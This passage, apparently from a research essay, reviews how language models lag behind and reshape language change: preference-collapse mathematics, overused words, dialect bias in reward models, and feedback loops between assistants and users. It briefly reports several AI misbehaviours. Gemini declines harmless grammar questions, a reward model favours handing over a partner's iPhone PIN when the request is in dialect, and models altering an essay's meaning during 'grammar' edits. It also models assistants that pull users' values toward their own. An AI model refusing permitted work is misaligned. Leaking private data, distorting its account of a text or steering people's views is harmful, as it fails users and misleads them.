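*GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026), a study of German, came closer to measuring unprompted use. It compared "er" (he) and "sie" (she) with "xier" and "en", two recently invented gender-neutral pronouns. A typical sentence was "The vet said that ___ does not work at weekends". German nouns and articles show gender, so the words for "the vet" could be masculine, feminine or in one of two gender-neutral forms. For each sentence, the pronoun to which a model gave the highest probability counted as its answer.

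With no earlier text, the seven models almost always matched "er" and "sie" to the noun. After a gender-neutral noun, they almost never chose "xier" or "en", although Mewes and colleagues counted either as correct. The models could repeat one of these pronouns once an introductory sentence had used it for the vet. They made more errors when the text went on to describe a second person with a different pronoun, mostly by giving the vet that person's pronoun. Across texts with up to five sentences about the second person, average accuracy was 67 per cent for "er", 63 for "sie", 67 for "xier" (with wide variation) and 23 for "en". Human annotators made no errors on a sample of 600.

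The models' failure to choose "xier" unprompted may reflect current usage rather than a lag behind it. German speakers have not agreed on a gender-neutral pronoun, and some non-binary people use "dey" or no pronoun at all, so a base model that matches usage should give a rare pronoun a low probability. Switching pronouns after the text has established one for a person is much more clearly a mistake. Mewes and colleagues tested mainly older models, including several descended from Google's BERT (2018), and no reasoning models, so current chatbots may do better.

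### What models can say about historical change

A model that could describe how usage had been changing might compensate for its training cutoff by extending the trend. *CORPORA AND AI / LLMs*, an undated page on English-Corpora.org, compares how ChatGPT-4o and a version of Google's Gemini described past changes with counts from large collections of dated texts. Both models are now old, and ChatGPT-4o came out in 2024.

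The models were good at identifying changes over long periods. When asked whether each of 36 adjectives had become more common, less common or neither over about a century, ChatGPT-4o matched counts of their use on 34 and Gemini on 31. ChatGPT-4o also correctly described slow grammatical changes, such as the replacement of "I haven't the time" by "I don't have the time". It may have been repeating linguists' published accounts, but nobody outside OpenAI can easily check this. Gemini mostly declined to answer the questions about grammar.

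Both models had trouble recognizing recent declines in usage. Of eight adjectives that had become less frequent since 2010, ChatGPT-4o identified two and Gemini one. Both wrongly classed "inept" and "hypocritical", for example, as having become more common. Yet both were right about all eight adjectives that had become more common. According to the page, the models may go by the total number of occurrences. Far more text survives from recent years, so a word can occur more often in total while its share of all words falls. This is a guess, but it would explain why the errors run mostly in one direction.

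The models also had to name the decade in which a word first became much more frequent. ChatGPT-4o's first answers were wrong by an average of 14 years for words tied to a known event or invention, such as "plutonium", and 28 years for other words, such as "workflow". The model probably inferred the dates more from general history than from any record of word frequencies.

If a model estimates that a word's use is growing when it is declining, even the direction of its forecast would be wrong. Developers who want forecasts would do better to supply usage counts than to rely on the model's estimates of them.

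### Retraining and continued training

The most thorough way to update a model is to train a new one on newer text. Kim and colleagues' results for two OpenAI models give some idea of the gain. GPT-5 has a cutoff of September 2024 and GPT-5.6 sol one of February 2026. For words collected from the web, the shares that they defined correctly were:

| Year the word appeared | GPT-5 | GPT-5.6 sol | Gain in points |
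|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 65% | 69% | 4 |
| 2021 | 58% | 64% | 6 |
| 2022 | 46% | 56% | 10 |
| 2023 | 35% | 56% | 21 |
| 2024 | 28% | 57% | 29 |
| 2025 | 23% | 42% | 19 |
| 2026 | 24% | 26% | 2 |

GPT-5.6 sol's largest gains over GPT-5 are on words from 2023 to 2025, which were new or unknown when GPT-5's training data ended. It gained almost nothing on words from 2026, most of which came too late for its own training data. Newer text probably accounts for most of the difference, because a model that was merely better would be expected to improve on words of every age. Each row covers only 59 to 183 words, so small differences mean little.

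A newer model is not always better at defining words. GPT-5.4 mini has a later cutoff than GPT-5, but it defined 32 per cent of the words from before its cutoff, while GPT-5 defined 51 per cent. Smaller models generally store fewer rare facts, and developers often make them for speed and low cost.

Retraining also takes time. GPT-5 came out 11 months after its cutoff, and GPT-5.6 sol came out five months after its own. A form whose share grows by one percentage point a month, as in the moving-average example, would gain another five points between the cutoff and release of a model like GPT-5.6 sol.

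Developers can instead continue training an existing model on recent text, which costs less than retraining from scratch but can make the model forget older material. Kim and colleagues conclude that keeping up with a language requires this kind of continual learning. Neither they nor Lee and colleagues tested it, so there is no measured gain for Korean words to compare with the gain from retraining.

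Rare new words are particularly hard for language models to keep up with. If a typical new word occurs in a handful of documents among millions, another year of ordinary text will add only a few more examples. During training, developers could repeat documents that contain new words, but the model might then use those words more often than people do.

### Web search, examples and definitions

Search and prompting leave a model's parameters alone and put the new information in front of it when it answers. Kim and colleagues compared both methods on words from after each model's cutoff:

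| Correct definitions | Word alone | With one example sentence | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 sol | 23% | 42% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 42% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 15% | 17% | 52% |

Web search gave the largest gain for all three models, though each figure rests on only about 50 words. It still left many words undefined. Of the 46 words that were too recent for all three models, they all failed to define nine even with search. At least one model had defined two of those nine from a single example sentence, so search results do not always replace a good example. Search also helps only if someone has written about the word, which is least likely for the newest words.

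A model with search has to recognise when it needs to look something up. In Hartmann's experiment, GPT-5 could open the Reddit thread around a comment to find out whom "they" meant. When the prompt told it to be cautious about opening threads, it opened 14 of the 34 it needed. Without that instruction, it opened 28 of the 34, but also 78 it did not need. It was right 94 per cent of the time when it answered without the thread and 84 per cent when it opened one. Hartmann thinks the extra text confused it, but GPT-5 may also have opened threads for the harder comments.

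Giving a model an example sentence takes fewer resources than a search and helps most models. In *KoNeoBench*, it raised the average score for definitions from 5.9 to 7.2 out of 10, and the score for sorting words into general subjects such as politics or health from 37 to 51 per cent. Lee and colleagues report that it also reduced the drop in scores on more recent words.

How much a correct definition helps depends on what the model has already learned about the word. When Kim and colleagues supplied definitions in the word-formation task, proprietary models improved by 10.8 points on words from after the cutoff but by only 3.3 points on earlier ones. On the earlier words, 12 per cent of answers changed from wrong to right and 8.6 per cent from right to wrong. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that a model's existing analysis of a familiar word is hard to correct. Some of this effect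 may come from disagreement over categories, since human annotators also disagreed about whether certain words were blends or abbreviations.

Familiar words whose usage has changed could be a bigger problem for search than for definitions. Both Korean benchmarks leave out old words with new meanings because the change is hard to date, so they test the kind of novelty that is easiest to notice. A model can detect that "danmato" is unfamiliar and look it up, but it has no such cue to look up "their" in "Everyone raised their hands", even if its training data came mostly from newspapers that still followed AP's old rule.

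## How training on human judgments favours one standard of language

A base model writes in many styles because it imitates the many people who wrote its training text. A chatbot built on that model usually writes in something closer to a single style, partly because feedback training can strongly favour one form even when nobody asked the raters about usage.

### From many raters to one style

No community of English speakers chose the raters to represent it, and developers publish little about who the raters are. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) reports that raters tend to be young, and that companies often hire them in the Global South and frequently underpay them.

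The developer may want raters to pick the more helpful or less harmful of two answers, but the raters' choices also depend on spelling, vocabulary and tone. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) note in *Rejected Dialects* that a single choice cannot record several qualities separately. When a rater picks an answer for its accuracy, the choice also counts as a preference for its wording.

The reward model trained on these choices normally receives the request and the answer but no information about the rater, so it gives each answer a single score. Suppose two answers differ only in "color" and "colour", and 70 per cent of raters always choose "color" while the rest always choose "colour". Under the Bradley-Terry model, the scores differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The difference would be the same if every rater chose "color" 70 per cent of the time. The reward model therefore can't distinguish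 two communities with firm and opposite standards from one community with a mild preference.

Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, give the formula for the best result under this objective:

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/τ)

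Here π₀(x) is the probability of answer x before this stage, π*(x) is its probability afterwards, and r(x) is its score. The number τ sets the strength of the penalty, and a low τ lets the model move further from π₀. With two possible answers, training multiplies the odds of the first by exp((r₁ − r₂)/τ).

Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, and 52 per cent of raters prefer the first. The scores then differ by only 0.08, but the effect depends heavily on τ:

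| τ | Probability of the first answer after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 69% |
| 0.05 | 83% |
| 0.02 | 98% |

At τ = 1 the model reproduces the raters' split, and any lower value exaggerates it. In the spelling example, a model at τ = 0.1 would write "colour" in about one answer in 4,800, although 30 per cent of raters always preferred it. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Jiancong Xiao and others, who call this "preference collapse" and trace it to the standard objective itself. DPO is designed to produce the same result.

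When a standard is changing, the exaggeration can move the model toward current usage or away from it. In the earlier corpus example, half of today's speakers used a new form that made up only 7 per cent of a 20-year corpus. With τ = 0.05, a 52 per cent preference for the new form would raise its probability from 7 to 27 per cent, while a 52 per cent preference against it would cut the probability to 1.5 per cent. A few raters who still follow an old rule taught in school could turn a narrow preference for the new form into one against it.

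Real training is messier than this calculation, because answers differ in many ways at once and developers usually stop before they reach the optimum. But a strong house style can emerge even when raters' preferences are weak.

### What people approve of and what they do

Raters reward answers they approve of, and people often behave in ways they wouldn't approve of. Shapira and colleagues tested whether this makes trained models worse at predicting behaviour. They compared 120 pairs of open-weight models, each a base model and a version that the same developer had trained further, usually on both feedback and example answers.

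The main test used 10,050 decisions people made in games with several rounds. In some games they split a sum of money, haggled over a price or decided whether to believe a seller. In others they played repeated matrix games, in which two players choose at the same time and a table gives the payoffs. The researchers gave each model the rules and history of the game and recorded the probability it assigned to the possible choices, such as "accept" and "reject". The model whose probabilities correlated better with people's decisions won the comparison. Shapira and colleagues excluded pairs of models in which neither predicted well.

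They also tested single-round matrix games and choices between lotteries, where the results reversed:

| Decisions to predict | Base model won | Trained model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, several rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion, several rounds | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation, several rounds | 25 | 1 |
| Matrix games, several rounds | 81 | 13 |
| Matrix games, one round | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

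The wording of the prompts does not explain the base models' advantage, because they still won five times as often as the trained ones when both models in a pair received the same plain text. The reversal even appeared within a single game, bargaining, where the trained models won 61 comparisons to 32 in the first round but lost 82 to 4 from the second round on.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that the extra training gives models a "normative bias". In a one-off choice, people stay fairly close to the textbook solution, and so do the trained models. Over several rounds, people return favours and retaliate, which the trained models underestimate. The same models did better on lotteries, which general damage from training would not explain. The researchers acknowledge that training may also have reinforced answers the models had already read, because single-round games are common in textbooks.

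None of these decisions concerned language, so any lesson for English is an inference, but the mechanism is the same. For example, Paula Froke of the AP sometimes wrote singular "they" naturally and then changed it. A base model might be better at predicting her first draft, while a model trained on feedback might be better at predicting her correction.

A bargaining model that predicts what people endorse instead of what they do is wrong about their behaviour. But correct English depends partly on what people accept, so a model that leans towards approved forms could judge correctness better, provided that its raters accept what the community accepts. The base models' advantage also appeared only once a game had a history, whereas choosing between "their" and "his" looks more like a one-off decision. The study is a good reason not to treat a chatbot's output as a sample of how people write,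 but it does not show which forms a chatbot will get wrong.

### Words that models overuse

Vocabulary provides more direct evidence. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) examined 26.7 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Between 2020 and 2024, "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words. It was one of 21 words that had spiked for no obvious scientific reason and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than human scientists did.

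The words were much rarer in Wikipedia, news text and other likely training sources than in ChatGPT's abstracts, so the model was probably not just reproducing the word frequencies in its training data. One popular theory was that the raters spoke varieties of English in which "delve" is common, such as Nigerian English. Juzek and Ward found no support for this in a collection of texts from national varieties of English, though the collection has only about a million words for most varieties.

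In their first experiment on raters, they asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words, and found no clear preference overall. Participants tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with chatbots.

In the 2025 study, Juzek and Ward compared two versions of a small Llama 3.2 model, one before and one after feedback training. Both versions continued 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020. The base version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words and the trained version 51.4 times. The trained version used 814 words significantly more than the base version, and it used 813 of them significantly more than the scientists who wrote the abstracts. The two versions also differ in other parts of their training, but Juzek and Ward know of no evidence that these differences cause overuse.

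They then had the trained model write many abstracts from the same keywords, and selected 30 pairs of similar length in which one abstract contained far more of the suspect words. They recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South, mostly in Africa, so that the group would resemble typical raters. After they removed careless responses, 52.4 per cent of the remaining 4,039 ratings favoured the abstract with more of the words. This preference is about as large as the one in the table for τ, so even a weak tendency could produce marked overuse.

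The result is less secure than Juzek and Ward suggest. Their main test treats all the ratings as independent, although each participant gave up to 20. A second analysis, which allows for differences between participants and between pairs, gives the same 52.4 per cent. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so an even split remains plausible. They call this result highly significant, but the test compares 52.4 per cent with zero instead of 50. They also did not train a model on the ratings to see whether it began to overuse the words. Feedback training is still the most plausible explanation for the overuse, mainly because of the difference between the two Llama versions.

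It is also unclear why raters might like these words. Hurried raters may treat an impressive word as a sign of quality instead of judging the content. Age could also play a part, because almost all of the 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT appeared, and younger people often lead such changes. If young raters passed on their own preferences, the model would be further along in this change than most speakers, even though its training text lags behind current usage.

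### What models do to a person's draft

A house style matters more when a model edits someone else's writing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) uses 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised a first draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

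| Change from the first draft | Students | Models, general revision | Models, "minimal" edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | Usually under 5% | Down 40–61% | Down 31–56% |
| Adjectives | Usually under 5% | Up 57–90% | Up 40–87% |

GPT-5-mini also used 27 per cent more nouns. The models changed the essays from first-person argument towards impersonal, academic prose, even when they were told to make only necessary corrections. Some edits changed the meaning too. One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was not ready for them. When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready.

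In a separate experiment, 100 Americans each wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o mini. The heavy users' essays had 50 per cent fewer pronouns, 14 per cent more nouns and 33 per cent more adjectives than the essays of people without access. This comparison is weaker because participants chose how much to rely on the model, and the heavy users may have written differently even without it. The student essays avoid that problem because the models and the students revised the same drafts.

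Abdulhai and colleagues did not test base models, and they suggest feedback training only as a possible cause. Heavy users in their study found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, yet were about as satisfied with them as people who had written without a model. If raters give only an overall preference between answers, their ratings might also fail to reflect this loss, and the reward model would then not learn to penalise it.

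### American English as the default

Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2024), in *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*, argue that chatbots treat Standard American English as the normal form of English. "Standard language ideology" is the belief that one variety of a language, usually that of people with more prestige, is better than the others. Smith and colleagues think that a chatbot reinforces this belief when it answers everyone in the same variety. They also say that no use of English is incorrect, which goes too far, but their argument doesn't depend on that claim.

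A study led by Fleisig examined how ChatGPT replied to messages in ten varieties of English. Replies to messages in Standard American English contained 22 per cent fewer of that variety's distinctive features than the messages did. The reduction was 28 per cent for British English and more than 84 per cent for each of the other eight varieties. Replies to those eight were also more often condescending or showed a failure to understand. In one example, ChatGPT was asked to answer a letter in Indian English that declined an invitation to a seminar, and it wrote another letter declining the invitation.

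That study is old, but newer work finds the same default and shows that it begins before feedback training. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms and counted them in training data. In six collections used for text prediction, the average share of American spellings ranged from 73 to 87 per cent. In 21 public datasets for later training, American forms made up 76 per cent of the matches, and 81 per cent in the subset for preferences, reward models and safety.

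These counts measure what the datasets contain, not which forms raters preferred. But even a slight preference would have a large effect. If a base model already uses American forms three times in four and raters prefer them 52 per cent of the time, feedback training would raise their share to 94 per cent at τ = 0.05.

Mire and colleagues looked for such preferences in 17 reward models. They took 1,843 requests, each with a better and a worse answer, and translated them into African American English using rules that speakers had checked. After translation, the reward models picked the better answer four percentage points less often on average. For a request for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model gave the higher score to a refusal in the original wording but to an answer that supplied a PIN in the translated version.

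All 17 reward models also scored the original answers higher than the translated ones. Stilted translations may partly explain this, because the results were mixed on 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated. Six models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the African American English version higher, and two showed no clear difference. However, these texts were not answers to requests, which are what reward models normally score. The loss of accuracy is therefore better established than a general tendency to score the dialect lower.

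### Whose usage a model should follow

A shared written standard has advantages. On Lewis's account of convention, writers do best to use the forms that their readers expect. For a medicine leaflet with readers in Lagos, Glasgow and Seoul, the forms that most of those readers learned at school are a sensible choice. A job applicant may want the English that employers accept, even while objecting to the employers' prejudices. Smith and colleagues note that teachers often defend Standard American English as a common language for their pupils, but they cite evidence that pressure to adopt it harms the achievement and self-image of Black students.

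A shared standard is easiest to justify for text addressed to strangers. The standard need not include American spelling, since few readers struggle with "colour", and having one doesn't excuse misunderstanding a letter in Indian English.

Copying each user's dialect has problems as well. When ChatGPT imitated the less favoured varieties, native speakers more often found the replies demeaning. A fluent imitation could also help outsiders pose as members of a community to manipulate it. Smith and colleagues conclude that no behaviour is clearly correct for general-purpose chatbots. This seems too pessimistic for many tasks, because the task often identifies the relevant community. An editor should keep to the author's variety unless the author asks for another, and a newspaper article should follow that newspaper's style. The choice is harder in open conversation, or when members of the same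 community disagree about a form, such as "they" for a named person.

*The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2024) argues that every language model is a model of some variety of language, whether or not its developers chose one. It defines a variety by who produces the language, in what setting and during what period. It proposes collecting training text that represents each part of the target variety, and perhaps giving more weight to groups that society has disadvantaged. This should help a model understand more people, but somebody still has to choose the target and the weights. Later feedback training could also undo the balance, as in the "colour" example, where the model began with both spellings equally likely.

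Juzek and Ward suggest hiring a more varied group of raters. That would change which form scores highest, but a reward model that averages everyone's choices into one score would still push the language model towards a single form. Telling the reward model which community an answer is for would be better, since "colour" could then score well for a British reader and "color" for an American one. The language model would also have to use this information, which current models do imperfectly. Nayeem and Rafiei found that asking models for British English moved them towards British forms but did not consistently remove the American default.

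## How AI output changes the standard it is learning

People who use a chatbot every day read a lot of its prose, and some of them pick up its habits. When a developer trains the next model on what these people write, that model learns from usage that the previous one has partly shaped. A change in the standard that comes about this way is called a performative shift.

*When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) points out that a person learns a language from the people around them and passes it on in conversation, whereas a language model combines the writing of a whole population, alters it in training and redistributes the result on a large scale. People still decide which forms to adopt.

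The moving-average learner described earlier did not affect the standard it followed. If a learner does affect the standard, a small gap between the two no longer shows that the learner has followed the community, because the community may have moved toward the learner instead.

### Stable points and good points

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of such loops. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

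Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution D. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution that results when a model with parameters θ is in use. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's penalty on an example Z, its performative risk is

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over examples Z drawn from D(θ)

Changing θ now changes both the predictions and the data. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower penalty when each is scored on the data it produces.

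Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic works for usage. Suppose a model writes a new form with probability q, and the share of people who use the form is

0.7 + 0.2 × (q − 0.5)

When a model uses the old and new forms equally often, it has no effect on usage, and 70 per cent of people use the new form. The first model learns from these people and sets q, its probability of using the new form, to 0.70, which raises the share of people using it to 74 per cent. A second model learns from that 74 per cent and raises the share to 74.8 per cent. The process settles at 75 per cent, where the model's probability matches the usage it helped to create.

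This point is stable but not optimal. Under the squared-error penalty from the coin example, the stable model's average penalty is 0.1875. A model with q = 0.83 would raise the share to about 77 per cent. It would be wrong about the share, but its average penalty would fall to 0.1833 because people who write more alike are easier to predict. A developer who minimised performative risk would therefore have a reason to make people's usage more uniform. Neither calculation includes what the writers would prefer.

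Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable point can even be the worst one. In a numerical version of their example, the data take the value z = 0.75θ and the penalty is −θz + θ²/2. For any fixed z, the best choice is θ = z. If θ starts at 1, retraining moves it to 0.75, then 0.56, and eventually to 0. Each retraining improves the fit to the latest data, but then the data shift. The first retraining lowers the penalty from −0.25 to −0.28, and the resulting shift raises it to −0.14. At θ = 0 the model is stable and its penalty is 0, the highest possible. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to a person in an echo chamber, whose ideas sound right only to the people who share them.

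Retraining does not always settle down, but Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the penalty is well behaved and the data respond only mildly to changes in the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to models that learn continually by showing that any method whose ordinary regret grows more slowly than time converges to stability. But the theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whereas English also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, so even a stable point would move.

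*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) applies the idea to values. It calls it "performative target shift" when an AI system influences the values by which people will later judge it. For instance, talking to AI systems every day might make people more willing to let them act on their own.

### AI-associated words in speech

Written text is poor evidence that AI has changed how people use language, because a chatbot may have drafted it. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compares news writing from 2020–2021 with news from 2023–2024. Words that AI models overuse became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight, with an average rise of 15 per cent, while matched comparison words fell by 4.5 per cent. Journalists may have changed their vocabulary, or they may have pasted in a model's sentences. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in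 Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) notes that counts of this kind do not distinguish between the two.

Unscripted speech largely avoids this problem. For *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) collected 22.1 million words from 1,326 episodes of 17 conversational podcasts about science and technology. About half the words came from before 2022, mostly from 2019 to 2021, and half from 2023 to 2025. The researchers left out 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release. For each podcast, they took equal numbers of episodes from the two periods.

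Their target list had 34 words that earlier research had linked to AI, of which 20 occurred in the podcasts. For comparison they used synonyms, such as "explore" and "examine" for "delve", and 87 of these occurred. Fourteen target words became more common and six less common. The weighted average rise was about 23 per cent, against a statistically insignificant 3 per cent for the synonyms. The results for single words varied widely:

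| Word | Uses per million before 2022 | Uses per million after 2022 | Change | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| surpass | 1.5 | 3.5 | +141% | Yes |
| boast | 0.8 | 2.0 | +140% | Yes |
| strategically | 1.7 | 3.3 | +88% | Yes |
| delve | 2.9 | 4.3 | +47% | No |
| align | 18.8 | 25.6 | +37% | Yes |
| significant | 39.7 | 46.6 | +17% | Yes |
| realm | 22.3 | 18.3 | −18% | Yes |
| crucial | 19.1 | 14.4 | −25% | Yes |

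Some of these changes are based on very few uses. "Boast", for example, went from about nine to 23. Equal numbers of episodes also did not contain equal numbers of words. Lex Fridman's podcast supplied 21 per cent of the words in the first period and 31 per cent in the second, so part of the change could reflect how he and his guests talk.

Anderson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the rise. Many of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, which may only have amplified the trend. "Align" may have risen because people now talk about AI alignment. There is also no world without ChatGPT to use as a comparison. They think a firm causal claim would require following individual speakers for years and recording how much AI-written language each one encountered.

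Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, try to estimate how often people would have said particular words if ChatGPT had not been released. The current version of their study uses 737,083 hours of podcasts across 824,634 episodes, recorded up to April 2026. They trained a classifier to pick out spontaneous speech by its sound. For each word, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other words whose combined frequency had followed the same path as that word's before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They left out close synonyms and words that ChatGPT clearly favours. The mix's frequency after the release is their estimate for the word without ChatGPT.

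| Use of "delve" compared with its synthetic control | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology podcasts | +44% | −15% |
| Education podcasts | +32% | −11% |
| Business podcasts | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all categories | +9% | −35% |

In sports podcasts, "delve" was slightly below its control even in the first period. The rise was therefore strongest where speakers were most likely to use ChatGPT or read its prose.

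Yakura and colleagues also scored 3,535 words by how much more often they appeared after GPT models edited a text. Of the 36 highest-scoring words, 28 showed accelerating use in speech after ChatGPT's release, 13 of them clearly, while two clearly slowed down. When the researchers repeated the test with 28 earlier dates, they found no such acceleration. This is better causal evidence than a comparison of two periods, though it would be weaker if ChatGPT had also changed the use of the control words. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer in speech.

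Their experiment gives more direct evidence about individuals. In an online picture game, 496 people worked with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. People adopt one another's words in conversation to a similar extent. The experiment did not test whether the effect lasted until the next day.

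"Delve" started to become less common in speech around the middle of 2024. By then people were publicly discussing it as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models had begun to use it less. Anderson and colleagues report a similar fall in PubMed abstracts, from about 22 uses per million words in 2024 to about 15 in early 2025. But in the podcasts, "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed above their controls. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes the same pattern in academic writing, where several marker words dropped sharply in early 2024 once people recognised them, while "significant" kept rising.

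None of this shows that AI has changed what counts as correct English. "Delve" was correct before ChatGPT, and what changed was how often people chose it. This is virtual drift, as defined earlier, not real drift. *Technohybridism* (2026) makes the related point that a change in a word's frequency does not show that its meaning has changed. Still, frequency affects what a base model learns, and if a form becomes common enough, people may start to accept it as correct.

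### The DeepMind model of changing values

Tomašev and colleagues study a similar loop for values, in which every user has a personal AI assistant. Their model has three main quantities. V is the user's values, M is the assistant's estimate of them, and E, the environment, is the set of values that would serve the user best in current conditions. Each is a list of numbers, but one number is enough to follow the argument:

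change in V per step = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M per step = λ(V − M)

In the first equation, α is how strongly the assistant pulls users towards its estimate of them, and w is how quickly people learn from experience. The second equation is the moving average from before, with learning rate λ.

Suppose E moves by v at every step. After a while V and M move at the same speed. The second equation then gives V − M = v/λ, the usual lag. Putting this into the first gives v = −αv/λ + w(E − V), and therefore

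E − V = (v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

With the default values of α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the user trails the environment by 40 times the drift per step, and the assistant trails it by 50 times. Without AI influence, the user trails it by 20 times the drift per step.

Under the study's main theorem, the combined error of user and assistant always rises with α when drift is steady. In the model, people delegate more to an assistant the closer M is to V. The gap between M and V is v/λ whatever the value of α, so α does not affect how much people delegate. But a higher α increases both errors, so its best value is zero. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "trust trap", in which people keep relying on an assistant that agrees with them after both have fallen behind.

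They also simulated sudden jumps in E, on a scale from −1 to 1. After a jump of 0.8, recovery took longer when influence was stronger, especially with α above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. After a jump of 1.5, a population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, but one with α = 0.5 stayed far from the new environment while still using its assistants heavily. Tomašev and colleagues describe this second population as trapped.

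That simulation ended 120 steps after the shock, however, and the two equations imply a slow recovery instead of a permanent trap. If E stays put after a jump, V always returns to it in the end, provided that w and λ are above zero. The following figures come from solving the equations with w = 0.05:

| Influence and learning rate | Lag under steady drift, in multiples of v | Steps to close half the gap after a shock | Gap left after 120 steps |
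|---|---|---|---|
| No AI influence | 20 | 14 | 0.2% |
| α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 | 40 | 25 | 6% |
| α = 0.1, λ = 1 | 22 | 15 | 0.4% |
| α = 0.5, λ = 0.1 | 120 | 80 | 37% |
| α = 0.5, λ = 1 | 30 | 21 | 2% |

Faster updating removes most of the problem. At λ = 1, the assistant replaces its estimate with the user's current values at every step, and the default lag falls from 40 to 22. Tomašev and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their simulations, though they warn that very fast updates could make a real system oscillate.

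The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the assistant learns only from the user, not from the environment. Under steady drift, the assistant's estimate always lags behind the user's, which lags behind the environment, so its influence can only hold people back. A real chatbot also learns from other people's writing and can search the news, so it may know about a change before a given user does.

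It is easy to relax this assumption. Let the assistant move towards a mixture of the environment, with weight g, and the user, with weight 1 − g. The user's lag becomes

E − V = v(1 + α/λ)/(w + αg)

With the default values and g = 0.5, the lag is 20, the same as without AI. If g is higher, the assistant helps the user keep up, and at g = 1 the lag is about 13. The break-even point is g = w/λ, however strong the influence is. The model therefore supports the conclusion that an assistant holds people back if it learns too little, or too slowly, about anything beyond their past values. This conclusion is narrower than the model's theorem suggests.

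The remedy that Tomašev and colleagues propose has a similar requirement. Their adaptive assistant reduces its influence and learns faster when the user is far from E, so it needs some measure of E, which the original assistant lacked. They acknowledge that a real system would have to use a proxy. An assistant with a good measure of E could also simply learn from that measure. They concede that their model treats every movement of E as one that people should follow, even though some changes in norms are harmful.

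For language there is a further difficulty. The environment in the basic model moves regardless of what people do, but the standard for correct English consists of what people do and accept. An extension comes closer, because in it E also moves towards the population's average values at a rate κ. Its speed is then

v = u/(1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ))

where u is the speed that outside causes alone would produce. If κ = w, the environment moves at half of u without AI influence and at a third of u with the default values. People who fall behind now slow the standard itself, an effect that Tomašev and colleagues call "double stagnation". A smaller lag could then be a bad sign, if it meant that the community had almost stopped changing.

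### The lock-in hypothesis

In the DeepMind model, each assistant keeps its user close to how that user was in the past. A chatbot that gives everyone similar answers could instead make people more alike. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that this could leave a whole population permanently convinced of something false.

In one mathematical model, many users and one AI estimate an unknown number. Each user receives a new, noisy measurement at every step and tells the AI their current belief. The AI combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. The users treat the report as independent evidence, although it contains their earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice and become too confident. The AI then learns from these overconfident beliefs.

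The outcome depends on trust. Let N − 1 be the number of users, m the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and k the weight each user gives to the AI's. If

(N − 1) × m × k > 1

the group is certain never to settle on the true value. At or below 1, new measurements eventually win and everyone finds it. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in.

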